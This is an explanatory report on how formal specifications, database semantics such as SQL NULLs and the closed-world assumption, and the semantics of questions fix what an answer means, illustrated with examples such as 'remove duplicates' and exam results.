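# How formal specifications capture the intended meaning of an AI system's queries and outputs

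## Queries, specifications and answers: the basic ideas

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, which outputs of a computer system count as correct for which inputs. Programmers write specifications so that a machine can check a program against them, and this has become more important as AI systems produce code faster than people can review it. A program can pass the check and still not do what the person asking had in mind, because the specification may not capture their intent.

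The request "remove duplicates" can be read in two ways. Given the list [1,2,3,2,4], one programmer might keep a single copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], while another might remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from HumanEval, a popular set of programming exercises, where the intended result is [1,3,4]. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the same example and notes that a typical language model, given only the request, writes code that produces [1,2,3,4].

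A postcondition can select the reading. It is a condition on a program's input and output that must hold once the program has finished. Lahiri's postcondition, in the programming language Python, has two lines, of which this is the opening one:

```
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

Here `numbers` is the list that goes in and `result` the list that comes out. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, so [1,2,3,4] fails, because the 2 occurs twice. Endres and colleagues stopped at an equivalent of this line. But an empty list also passes it, having no members that could break the rule, and Lahiri therefore adds a converse:

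```
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

Now every number that occurs once in the input must appear in the result. The empty list fails and [1,3,4] passes, but [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] also pass, because neither line restricts the order of the result or forbids repeats. Most people who wanted [1,3,4] would reject both.

### From strings of symbols to sets of pairs

The asker is the person who wants the list. The query is the question as the system receives it, in English or a formal language. The output is what the system returns before anyone interprets it, in this case some digits, commas and brackets.

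The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines a formal language as a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, built up by explicit rules. These rules, the syntax, determine which strings belong to the language, while the semantics determines what they mean. Because the rules are strict, each formula has only one parse. The English sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" has two, depending on where the listener puts the pause, but in a formal language the writer must use parentheses to show the grouping. Someone must still choose which formula to write, since both readings of "remove duplicates", for example, have unambiguous formalizations.

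The sentence "He is killing all of them" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what "he" and "them" refer to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory*, "he" is Mr Alfonso Arblaster and "them" refers to the pigeons in his loft. Logicians call this added information an interpretation, and they call an interpretation that makes the sentence true a model of it (a sense unrelated to language models). A sentence can also have unintended models, which its author never had in mind. So the fact that a formula is true under some interpretation is no evidence that it is about what its author meant.

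Once the interpretation is fixed, a formula with free variables defines the set of values that satisfy it. If the variables range over the integers and "+" means addition, the formula v₁ + v₁ = v₂ is true of the pairs (−3, −6), (15, 30) and (0, 0), and false of (3, 3). Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, apply the same idea to programs. A formula's denotation, or what it stands for, is the set of assignments of values to its variables that make it true. If the variables are a program's input and output, the denotation is a set of input-output pairs. The denotation of Lahiri's postcondition pairs the input [1,2,3,2,4] with the outputs [1,3,4] and [4,3,1], but not with [1,2,3,4]. Two formulas can differ as strings but have the same denotation, as they would if one repeated each of the other's assertions.

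A set of pairs is a mathematical object, and it becomes a specification only when someone takes it to govern a program. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, gives the example of the definition of the greatest common divisor, which describes a relation between three numbers and doesn't mention a program. If a program disagrees with this definition, a programmer who treats the definition as a specification corrects the program, but someone who found the program on a scrap of paper and is using the definition to guess what it computes corrects the guess.

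### Too loose, too strict, faithful

S is the set of pairs that a specification admits, and I is the intended set, the pairs that the asker would accept as right. The specification is too loose if S contains a pair outside I, too strict if I contains a pair outside S, and faithful if S = I.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness in this way and illustrates the failures with a search task. The program receives a sorted list and a number k, and must return the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. For the list [10,20,20,20,30] and k = 20, the right answer is 1. A specification is too loose if it requires only that the returned position hold a 20, because it also accepts 3. A specification is too strict if it always requires a position in the list, because it rejects −1, the right answer when k is 24. A checker may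 certify a wrong program if the specification is too loose, or reject a right one if it is too strict.

It is easy to avoid only one of these faults. The formula "true" is never too strict because it accepts every pair of input and result, and "false" is never too loose because it accepts none. A plain misreading of the query tends to produce a specification with both faults. For the reading that keeps one copy of each number, Endres and colleagues give a postcondition that requires the input and the result to have the same number of distinct values. For someone who wanted [1,3,4], this is too loose, since it accepts [1,2,3,4], and too strict, since it rejects [1,3,4]. It is also too loose for someone who wanted [1,2,3,4], since it accepts [7,8,9,10], which has four distinct values too.

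Most specifications also contain a precondition, which defines the legitimate inputs. Agarwal and colleagues exclude pairs with illegitimate inputs from the set S. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, admits every pair with an illegitimate input, along with every pair that satisfies the postcondition. Narrowing the precondition therefore shrinks S under the first convention and enlarges it under the second. The definitions of "too loose" and "too strict" assume the first convention.

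Nobody has an explicit copy of the intended set. Lahiri writes that the user is the only authority on a specification's correctness, and Dai and colleagues write that only the user knows the intended denotation. Researchers therefore work with stand-ins, usually a reference program or a list of known right and wrong outputs, and these can be mistaken. In one exercise in *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written specifications, several arrangements of the same pairs were valid. The answer key listed one of them as wrong, so the benchmark wrongly penalized a specification that accepted it for being too loose.

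A deeper worry is that the asker may have no view on some inputs. One HumanEval exercise asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The description does not cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty, and Dai and colleagues found that both answers had plausible formalizations. The definition of I relies on what the asker *would* accept, which may not always be settled before someone asks them.

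### "Sound" and "complete"

Researchers call these two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. In a HumanEval exercise that Dai and colleagues discuss, the program must return the largest index at which a number in a list is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For [6,0,1,2,3] the answer is 1. The formalization that a language model produced most often accepted every right answer, but it also accepted −1 for any list. Dai and colleagues call this formula "complete but unsound", while in Lahiri's terms it is sound but incomplete.

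Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Dai and colleagues reverse the terms, so that a sound specification admits only what the user intended and a complete one admits all of it. Agarwal and colleagues follow this usage, as does *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications that language models write for the Rust verifier Verus. *SpecRL* uses the terms as Lahiri does, but compares the specification with an existing program rather than with the user's intention.

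| Source | Word for "not too strict" | Word for "not too loose" |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | sound | complete |
| SpecRL | sound | complete |
| Endres and colleagues | correct | complete |
| CodeSpecBench | correct | complete |
| Dai and colleagues | complete | sound |
| Agarwal and colleagues | complete | sound |
| VerusEval | complete | sound |

Both usages are reasonable. Logicians call a system of deduction sound if it derives only valid arguments and complete if it derives all of them. Dai and colleagues follow this pattern, calling a specification sound if it admits only intended pairs and complete if it admits all of them. *SpecRL* starts from the program and calls a specification sound if it covers everything the program can do. But without the definitions, a reader of both papers can't tell whether a "sound but incomplete" specification lets wrong answers in or keeps right ones out.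 From here on, this report uses "too loose" and "too strict" instead.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. Verification checks whether the output, or the program that produces it, meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what the asker meant. NIST, the US standards agency, defines verification as confirmation that a system fulfils "specified requirements", while one definition in its *validation* entry refers to a stakeholder's "true needs and expectations". In 1984 the engineer Barry Boehm summarised verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" (quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*).

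Verification establishes that the pair of input x and output y lies in S, the set of pairs the specification permits. The asker wants to know whether it lies in I, the set of pairs they intended. The first implies the second if S is a subset of I, that is, if the specification is not too loose, but verification does not check this. In an example from *VerusEval*, the task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The code and its machine-written specification passed the verifier, but the specification required only that the result have the minimum length, not that it come from the collection. For a collection containing [1,2] and [3], it permits the answer [9].

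A test is a small specification, so it has the same problem. The newsletter Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) gives the example of a test that the maximum of [1,3,2] must be 3. A program that returns the largest absolute value passes this test but would report 5 as the maximum of [−5, 1]. More tests narrow the set of programs that pass. A proof covers all inputs rather than a few, but it shows only that the program satisfies the given formula.

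Validation is also a different kind of work. Turner describes gathering a client's requirements as building an empirical theory. Interviews and trials can refute the theory until the parties settle on a version and start to hold programs to it. Alan Turing had already distinguished in 1950 between errors of functioning, where a machine fails to carry out its instructions, and errors of conclusion, where it carries them out but still does not do the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* counts it as an error of conclusion when a program correctly meets a specification that fails to express what its users required.

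### Where meaning can go missing

Suppose the list gives the customer number for each order a shop has received. Customer 2 ordered twice, and customers 1, 3 and 4 ordered once each. The answer can then differ from what the asker wanted at three points.

One mismatch is between the question and the formula. The shopkeeper wants to know who has ordered, but the formula selects only customers who ordered exactly once, so it leaves out customer 2, who ordered more than once.

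Another gap lies between the formula and the world. Suppose the shopkeeper wants the one-time customers and the formula is exactly right about the numbers. If one person has registered twice, as customer 1 and customer 4, then [1,3,4] includes a person who ordered twice, but every assertion still passes because the assertions are about integers. The computer is also part of the world. The philosopher James Fetzer objected in 1988 that deduction can show a program to be correct relative to its specification, but only observation can show that the physical computer running it will behave accordingly.

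The last place an error can occur is in how someone reads the output. Even if the formula and the records are both correct, a colleague who finds [1,3,4] on the shopkeeper's desk may mistake it for the full list of customers, because the output has no label.

Views differ on which of these links gives an answer its meaning. On the specification view, an output means what the specification's semantics assigns to it, and an asker who wanted something else needed a different specification. On the question-and-context view, [1,3,4] is an answer only relative to a question asked in a particular setting, and the same string can answer different questions. On the intention view, what the asker meant determines the answer's meaning, and the query's wording and the formula are both attempts to express it. On the world-connection view, the 3 in the output stands for a certain customer because of how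 the system is connected to that customer, and a formula alone cannot supply that connection.

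## The view that the specification fixes what an answer means

The case for the specification view starts from the observation that a program that turns [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] has made no mistake until someone states what it should return. A defender can admit that askers have intentions, but no one can tell whether an output meets an intention until that intention is stated precisely. Once it is, the output means what the statement's semantics assigns to it, whatever else the asker may have been thinking.

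### A standard that a program can fail

The philosopher Raymond Turner wrote in 2011 that something is a specification "when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this phrase and shows why an artefact needs such a standard. Suppose a phone app meant to block call centres starts blocking the owner's friends. If the app's function were whatever its workings enable it to do, blocking friends would be a new function. To call it a fault, the owner needs a standard other than the app's behaviour.

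Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour may not determine which function it computes. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If engineers let high stand for "true", the circuit computes "and". If they let high stand for "false", it computes "or", because the output is then false only when both inputs are false. Measuring the circuit cannot settle which of the two it computes.

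For the greatest common divisor, Turner writes the standard as a condition on all numbers x, y and z: if the program returns z when given x and y, then z is their greatest common divisor. A program that never returned anything would also satisfy this condition, so a full specification must require a result as well. The condition is true or false only if each of its parts, including the program, has a definite denotation. In *Programming languages as technical artifacts*, Turner points out that the strings of a programming language don't by themselves determine when a program is correct, and that its constructs also need semantic content. The careful form of the view therefore gives authority only to a string together with a semantics.

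In *The Specification of 'Specification'*, Partridge and Galton (1995) found that the word "specification" has several overlapping meanings but no single agreed one that holds up under close scrutiny. The argument needs only one of these meanings, a formal statement of which outputs are right for which inputs.

### Dijkstra against programming in English

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known defence of formal languages in a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He was answering people who blamed the difficulty of programming on its symbols and hoped for machines that would take instructions in Dutch or English. They assumed that the total amount of work was fixed and that such a machine would take over part of it. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is also work, and that a badly chosen interface can increase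 the work on both sides.

His evidence came from the history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that the subject moved on only when Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole designed symbolisms for it. A manipulation of a formal text is legitimate if it satisfies a few simple rules, and those rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid when writing in their native language. On his account, the naturalness of ordinary language is the ease with which we can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

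Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in native tongues would be as difficult to make as to use. That turned out to be wrong, since people now get working programs from language models by asking in English. His point about hidden defects holds up better. When the model in Lahiri's example is asked to "remove duplicates", it writes code for one of the two readings, and nothing in the request shows that there was a choice. But the protection he praised is limited, because the rules of a formal language exclude only ill-formed statements and illegitimate steps, and a postcondition that accepts the empty list is neither.

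### Does a program need a purpose?

If correctness always depends on a specification, one might also make the specification part of what a program is. Turner leaned this way in a 2018 book, asking whether anyone could analyse what programs are without mentioning their intended function. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, answered that one can. He framed the question as whether a program has the form "In order to accomplish goal G, do A" or just "Do A".

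Rapaport chose "Do A". A program written to compute one function may in fact compute another and still properly express an algorithm. A program that performs arbitrary arithmetic for no reason is also still a program. He compares programs to sentences, which speakers usually design to express a thought but which a linguist can study without knowing that thought.

He had once been in the same position as the machine. Before teaching a class on spreadsheets, which he had never used, he followed his assistant's instructions to put a number in the first cell and another in the second, then type an equals sign in the third and click on the other two. He had no idea that he was adding. When he found out, he wanted to know why nobody had told him before they began.

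Turner also argued that a program's basic instructions must have meaning, because the program gets its meaning from them and would otherwise be meaningless, which he thought absurd. Rapaport replied that the basic instructions need only an internal meaning, a role among the other symbols. For example, a teaching language for a simulated robot called Karel has a `turnleft` instruction but none for turning right, so programmers define `turnright` as three left turns. This definition gives the string `turnright` a use within the program but not the meaning of the English words, since Karel actually turns 270 degrees to the left.

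Turner and Rapaport disagree less than they seem to about what matters for answers. Rapaport shows that one can identify a program without knowing its purpose. But when he describes the program that computes the wrong function, he has to mention the function someone intended, which he says may be difficult or even logically impossible to work out. The standard for calling the function wrong must therefore come from outside the program's text, as Turner's view requires. The spreadsheet example also gives the specification view some support, because the spreadsheet's rules made the number in the third cell the sum of the other two before Rapaport knew it was.

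### When the file is silent

An airline's database records only two flights, one from A to B and one from B to C. A traveller asks whether there is a flight from A to C, meaning a direct one. In ordinary logic, the database would justify a "yes" if the recorded facts implied that the flight exists, and a "no" if they implied that it doesn't. They imply neither, so the answer is "unknown".

Most people with a timetable would say "no". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named and defined the rule behind this inference. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats a simple positive statement as false if it can't prove it. Under the open-world assumption, the system relies only on the recorded facts and leaves undecided anything they don't settle.

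In one of Reiter's examples there are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B, and that c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, the database returns nobody under the open-world assumption, since it contains no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption it returns c and d. To get that answer without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to record that c and d do not teach B. Covering every such question would take eight negative facts, and in a realistic database the negative facts would vastly outnumber the positive ones.

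The assumption requires complete knowledge of the subject. If the school doesn't know whether a teaches C, the missing entry will still count as a "no". The assumption can even make a consistent database contradictory. Suppose the airline's file contains only the statement that there is a flight from A to C or from A to D. The system can't prove that either flight exists, so it concludes that neither does, which contradicts the file. Reiter proved that the assumption never causes such a contradiction in a consistent database made up of Horn clauses, which can state facts and if-then rules but not an open "this or that".

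The specification view can easily account for the traveller case. The correct answer is "no" under one specification of what counts as an answer and "unknown" under the other, and both specifications are definite.

### Ann's missing number

Things get harder when a record exists but part of it is blank. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, marks a blank with the word NULL. Suppose a table of contacts gives Bob's number as 555 and Cy's as 777, and has NULL for Ann. Someone runs this query, in which `<>` means "is not equal to":

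```
SELECT name FROM contacts
WHERE phone = 555 OR phone <> 555
```

The query returns Bob and Cy but not Ann, although any number in place of her NULL would satisfy the condition. *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers* (Libkin, 2015) discusses a query of the same kind and sets out the rules that produce this result. SQL's three truth values are true (1), unknown (½) and false (0). A comparison that involves NULL gets ½. "Or" takes the larger of two values, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. For Ann, both comparisons get ½, so the whole condition gets ½, and WHERE drops her row because it keeps only rows that get 1.

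Database theorists have a different standard, which they call certain answers. Fill in the blanks in every possible way, so that the incomplete database D turns into a collection ⟦D⟧ of complete ones. Run the query Q on each of these and keep only what appears in every result:

certain(Q, D) = ⋂ {Q(D′) : D′ ∈ ⟦D⟧}

Ann's number is 555 in some of the completed tables and something else in the rest. The condition holds in all of them, so Ann is a certain answer, along with Bob and Cy. If the query's condition were just `phone = 555`, Bob would be the only certain answer. When a query returns the number as well as the name, Ann's row differs from one completed table to the next, so the intersection drops it. Libkin fixes this with a second definition that keeps the row, blank included, if its filled-in version appears in every result.

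SQL doesn't compute certain answers, and the obstacle is computing time. SQL's own rules are very quick to apply, but computing certain answers for the full range of queries that SQL's logical core can express is likely to take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the database, according to *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020).

SQL can leave out certain answers, and Console and colleagues show that it can also return answers that are not certain. Their example is a bookshop with three orders, o1, o2 and o3. Customer c1 has paid for o1, and customer c2 has made a payment for which the order number is blank. A query for customers without a paid order returns c2, even though c2 has paid for something. The inner part of the query checks for a paid order of c2's. This check evaluates to "unknown", and SQL discards the row as if the result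 were "false". The outer NOT then turns this "false" into "true". Libkin found that if the system keeps "unknown" as a separate value until the end, and reserves "false" for what no filling of the blanks could make true, every complete row it returns is a certain answer.

Certain answers also leave out information. A query for unpaid orders in the same shop has no certain answers, because the blank payment might have been for o2 or o3. But two payments can't cover three orders, so the shopkeeper can be sure that at least one of o2 and o3 is unpaid, without knowing which. Reiter's 1977 definitions allow this kind of result, which he called an indefinite answer.

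All of this assumes that Ann has a phone. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of NULL. It can mean that a value exists but is unknown, that the attribute doesn't apply, that there is no information either way, that the data are dirty, or that someone preferred not to record the value. If Ann has no phone, it is far from obvious that she belongs on a list of people whose number is or is not 555. The definition of certain answers can't settle this, because it starts by replacing the NULL with a number.

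### One query, several answers

Whether Ann appears in the result depends on which semantics the system applies, even when the query and the table stay the same. Another possibility is a version of SQL with only two truth values, in which comparing a blank with a number gives "false". *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic*, a 2020 paper, develops such a version. The rules give the following results for two ways of writing the condition.

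| Condition | SQL as it is | Two-valued SQL | Certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `phone = 555 OR phone <> 555` | Ann out | Ann out | Ann in |
| `phone = 555 OR NOT (phone = 555)` | Ann out | Ann in | Ann in |

In the two-valued version, `phone = 555` and `phone <> 555` are both false for Ann. `NOT (phone = 555)` is therefore true for her, so it gives a different result from `phone <> 555`, although most people would take the two conditions to be synonyms.

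Existing SQL behaves similarly. Aref and colleagues give three standard ways to ask for everything in a table R that is not in a table S. If R contains 1 and a null (a missing value), and S contains only a null, the first query returns nothing, the second returns all of R, and the third returns just the 1. The first two compare values, and any comparison with a null is "unknown". The third uses a set operation, which treats nulls as equal. SQL also treats "unknown" as false in a WHERE clause but as true in a constraint, a rule that the data must not violate.

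These differences seldom affect a query's result. Aref and colleagues report that two-valued and three-valued evaluation agree on all but one query in two standard benchmarks. The two-valued version can also express everything the three-valued one can, and respondents in a user study preferred it by about two to one. SQL's designers could therefore have chosen two-valued evaluation, much as the designers of Lean, a proof checker, had to pick some value for division by zero.

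The objection to the specification view is that nothing in the typed formula determines this choice. Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, credits Reiter with observing that there are "two equally reasonable ways" of interpreting what a database contains. If both are reasonable and the formula doesn't specify which to use, then something outside the formula determined what the answer would mean. A defender can say that a specification is a string plus a semantics, as in Turner's careful version, so each column of the table represents a different specification. That is fair, but the asker typed only a string, and someone still has to say which specification she was using.

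### Writing the choice down

The natural reply is to put the choice into the formula. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, argued that a database should be viewed as a theory in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". The theory would state the assumptions that database users make tacitly, among them that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. Two years later he showed how to extend this to blanks, in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases* (Reiter, 1983). In his style, the airline's file becomes:

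```
Flight(x, y) ↔ (x = A ∧ y = B) ∨ (x = B ∧ y = C)
A ≠ B,  A ≠ C,  B ≠ C
```

The first line means there is a flight from x to y exactly when x is A and y is B, or x is B and y is C. The second line means the names stand for different cities. A flight from A to C would require C to be B, or A to be B, and the second line excludes both. So "there is no flight from A to C" follows from these lines by ordinary logic, and the system no longer needs a special rule about failed proofs.

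Ann's blank gets its own name, say ω, and the theory includes the formula that Ann's number is ω. It also includes 555 ≠ 777, but no formula that ω differs from either number. Since "ω = 555 or ω ≠ 555" is a truth of logic, Ann satisfies the condition and appears in the answer. If the user learns that Ann's number is not 777, the user can add ω ≠ 777 to the theory.

The output also has to be read differently. For a yes-or-no query, an empty result in Reiter's system means "I don't know". To get a "no", the user must ask the negated question and receive a "yes". Someone used to other databases would misread the empty result, since nothing in it shows the difference.

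This reply is useful because it turns an engine's unstated rule into a sentence that the asker can inspect and dispute. The line about flights is now a claim about the airline that could be false. If the airline opened a route from A to C this morning, the "no" still follows from the theory, but it is wrong. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith based an argument about the limits of program verification on this gap between model and world.

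Reiter conceded that he had not fully captured what blanks mean. In his theory, ω differs from other names only in lacking some inequalities, so users cannot ask "Who are the known suppliers of this part?". He thought that capturing this part of the meaning required a modal logic of belief, which has its own semantics and has symbols for what is known as well as for what is true.

### Where the regress stops

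Even without the new logic, Reiter's formulas depend on an unwritten instruction to return only what follows from them in ordinary logic. An engine that follows this instruction returns "I don't know" when asked whether Ann's number is 555. An engine that applies the closed-world rule of 1977 to the same formulas fails to prove that the number is 555 and returns "no". One could add a sentence forbidding the closed-world rule, but an engine would still need some rule for processing that sentence.

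*Implementation is semantic interpretation* (Rapaport 2005) describes the chain in general terms. People understand one domain through another. A student record in a program, for example, corresponds to a student in one direction, and to data in machine language and finally to bits in the other. Rapaport argues that the chain has to end in a domain that someone understands in its own terms, through its parts and their relations, which he calls syntactic understanding. This ends the regress for a machine, which can apply the rules for 1, ½ and 0 without interpreting them as anything. But the two-valued engine can apply different rules in the same way, so a system's ability to follow its rules is no reason to think the asker was relying on those rules.

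In Turner's account, the chain ends when developers stop revising their theory of what clients want and start judging programs by it. The theory has then been "hardened into a rule", a phrase he takes from Wittgenstein. His strongest example is the lambda calculus, a formal system for computing with functions that Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. Some theorists hold that its rules of calculation define it, so a mathematical model that violates them is not a model of the calculus. As Turner reads him, the logician Dana Scott gave authority to the models instead, so rules without a model would have to change. Both sides have the same rules and models, and nothing in either determines which should govern.

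Turner gives the better account of how the regress ends, and on that account the specification alone doesn't fix what an answer means. It does so only within a chosen semantics. SQL's rules, for example, determine whether Ann belongs in SQL's result. But people choose the semantics or inherit it from a standards committee, and adding formulas never quite removes the need for that choice, though it can make the choice much less contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel regress about trust, in which a program that verifies other programs needs verifying itself. Arkoudas and Bringsjord answered in 2007 that this regress can stop at a proof checker, which is relatively small and easier to verify. The regress about meaning can probably stop in a similar way. An asker and a programmer who would read a blank differently may well agree on how to read Reiter's formulas,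 and then they need no further specification for their purposes.

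## The view that the question and its context fix what an answer means

The output "yes" means that Ann passed if the question was "Did Ann pass?", and that at least one person passed if the question was "Did anyone pass?". A semantics for the word "yes" alone can't account for the difference, and the asker doesn't need one because she knows what she asked. On the question-and-context view, answers normally get their meaning this way, so a formal specification is useful to the extent that it records the question and its context.

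The view rests on the idea that understanding a question means knowing what would count as its answer. Bittner (1998), in *Cross-Linguistic Semantics for Questions*, imagines a student who asks during an exam what one of the questions means. A helpful examiner will convey what sort of statement would be the answer if it were true, without giving the answer away. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1997), in the handbook chapter *Questions*, note that the word "question" can refer to a sentence, the act of asking, or the thing someone asks, and they study the last of these. A query is a sentence, so one query can express several questions in this sense.

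### Three students and eight worlds

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each passed or failed an exam. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of results. Semanticists call each combination a possible world, and they identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. "Ann passed" is true in four worlds: the one where all three passed, the one where only Ann and Ben passed, the one where only Ann and Cal passed, and the one where only Ann passed.

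Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, starts from the word "who". A name such as "Ann" stands for one person, but "who" stands for a set of people. Applying "passed" to each member in turn gives a set of propositions, and "Who passed?" denotes that set:

{Ann passed, Ben passed, Cal passed}

Hamblin treats a plain statement as a question with only one alternative, a Hobson's choice, so the same rules cover both.

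Hamblin's set contains the possible answers, true or not, and is the same in every world. Karttunen (1977), in *Syntax and Semantics of Questions*, keeps only the true ones. If Ann and Ben passed and Cal failed, the set for "Who passed?" is {Ann passed, Ben passed}, and if everyone failed, it is empty. Karttunen's evidence comes from questions inside longer sentences. "John told Mary that Bill and Susan passed the test" can be true even if John was wrong about the results, but "John told Mary who passed the test" implies that he told her the truth. Karttunen admits that he has no conclusive argument against Hamblin's version.

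Neither theory explains why "Ann passed" is on the list and "only Ann passed" is not. False beliefs raise another problem. Suppose only Ann passed, and a teacher believes that Ann and Ben both did. Karttunen's set contains only "Ann passed", which the teacher knows is true. By Karttunen's first definition of knowing the answer, the teacher therefore knows who passed, which seems wrong.

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, avoid both problems by requiring a true answer to be exhaustive. Two worlds w and v belong together if the exhaustive answer is the same in both, which for "Who passed?" means:

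{x : x passed in w} = {x : x passed in v}

The question sorts the worlds into a partition, a set of cells that don't overlap and together include every world. A complete answer picks out one cell, and a partial answer rules out at least one. The teacher who wrongly believes that Ben passed has picked the wrong cell.

| Question | Cells | Output | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who passed? | eight, with one world each | "Ann", as the full list | 1 |
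| Who passed? | eight, with one world each | "Ann", as a partial list | 4 |
| Did Ann pass? | two, with four worlds each | "yes" | 4 |
| Did anyone pass? | two, with seven worlds and one | "yes" | 7 |

The partition also shows when an ambiguity in the output matters. If a system answers "Ann" when asked who passed, a user who wants the full list needs to know whether Ann was the only one. If the user only wants to know whether anyone passed, the answer is yes on either reading.

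Partitions don't fully capture how an output connects with a question. "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?" divide the worlds identically, but "yes" answers only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a remedy by the linguist Manfred Krifka, who represents a question as a function together with the set of inputs it can take. For "Who passed?", the function turns a person into the proposition that this person passed, and the set contains the three students. Given the output "Ann", the function returns "Ann passed". Readers do much the same when they look at a name in a column of query results, and if they don't know the query, they have no function to apply to the name.

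### When one name is enough

Someone who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" usually needs to hear about only one newsagent. Similarly, a tutor who wants a successful student to help with next year's class may ask "Who passed?" and be satisfied with "Ann", or with "Ben" if he passed too. Both answers are true in the worlds where Ann and Ben both passed, so they overlap and can't be cells of a partition.

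Inquisitive semantics, which linguists and logicians have developed since about 2009, therefore defines an answer differently, as a response that resolves the issue. A question's meaning is the set of all propositions that do so. Together, these propositions must cover every possible world. The set must also contain every proposition stronger than one of its members, because extra information can't make a resolved issue unresolved. For the tutor, "Ann passed" resolves the issue, and so do "only Ann passed" and "nobody passed". "Ann or Ben passed" doesn't, because the tutor still wouldn't know whom to call.

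Theorists tried a simpler approach, listing the pairs of worlds that the asker has no need to tell apart, but it failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example that also applies to the exam. Suppose the tutor already knows that exactly two students passed, which leaves three possible worlds: Ann and Ben passed, Ann and Cal passed, or Ben and Cal passed. Any two of these worlds have a successful student in common, so the tutor could act without telling them apart, and all three pairs go on the list. Someone with nothing left to ask would have the same list, yet the tutor still has something to ask, because no student passed in all three worlds.

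Knowing one true answer may be enough to know where to buy something, but also believing a false answer undermines that knowledge. In an example from the philosopher B. R. George, Newstopia sells Italian newspapers and PaperWorld, a stationer's, does not. Two people know that Newstopia sells them, but one also believes that PaperWorld does. George argues that only the person without the false belief knows where to buy an Italian newspaper.

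*Question meaning = resolution conditions* defends inquisitive semantics and the thesis in its title. It deliberately leaves context aside, which is reasonable for a theory of what kind of thing a question is. But a tutor and an exam office may both type "Who passed?" and, in this theory, be asking questions with different meanings.

### What the words leave open

Scholars disagree about whether a question like the tutor's is ambiguous in itself. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka thought that such sentences have two readings, one that requires only a single instance and one that requires them all. Karttunen disagreed, because "John remembers who came although he doesn't remember that Mary came" sounds like a contradiction. He concluded that how complete an answer should be depends on the circumstances in which someone asks. On either view, a system that receives only the sentence cannot determine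 from it whether to stop after the first name.

The sentence also doesn't specify which people the question is about. Hamblin's definition of "who" covers all human beings, so "the Pope passed" is a possible answer to "Who passed?". Nobody in a meeting about three students would consider that answer, but a university's database may hold forty thousand names, and the query has to restrict them.

Typed questions also lack intonation, which can show what is being asked. "Did Ann or Ben pass?" can be a yes-or-no question, with six worlds in the "yes" cell and two in the "no" cell. If the voice rises on "Ann" and falls on "Ben", the speaker is asking which of them passed. Karttunen notes that Finnish has a different word for "or" in each case, so Finnish speakers can make the distinction in writing.

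In the 1990s the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg proposed that whether an answer resolves a question also depends on the asker's goal and what the asker already knows. In his example, a passenger about to get off a plane in Helsinki knows where she is if she can say "Helsinki". If she gives the same answer while getting out of a taxi in the city center, the driver may well conclude that she doesn't know where she is.

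Robert van Rooij later used decision theory to make this precise. The asker must choose an action, and an answer A is worth the improvement it brings to her best choice:

value(A) = max over actions a of E[u(a) | A] − max over actions a of E[u(a)]

Here u(a) is the payoff of action a and E is its expected value. Suppose all eight worlds are equally likely. The tutor picks one helper and gains 1 if that student passed. Before the answer, the tutor's best expected payoff is 1/2. "Ann passed" raises it to 1, and "only Ann passed" can't raise it further. A clerk who prints certificates gains 1 only if exactly the right students get them, so the clerk's best expected payoff starts at 1/8. "Ann passed" raises it to 1/4, and "only Ann passed" raises it to 1. The tutor and the clerk can therefore type the same question, but the tutor needs only a partial list of who passed, while the clerk needs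 the full list.

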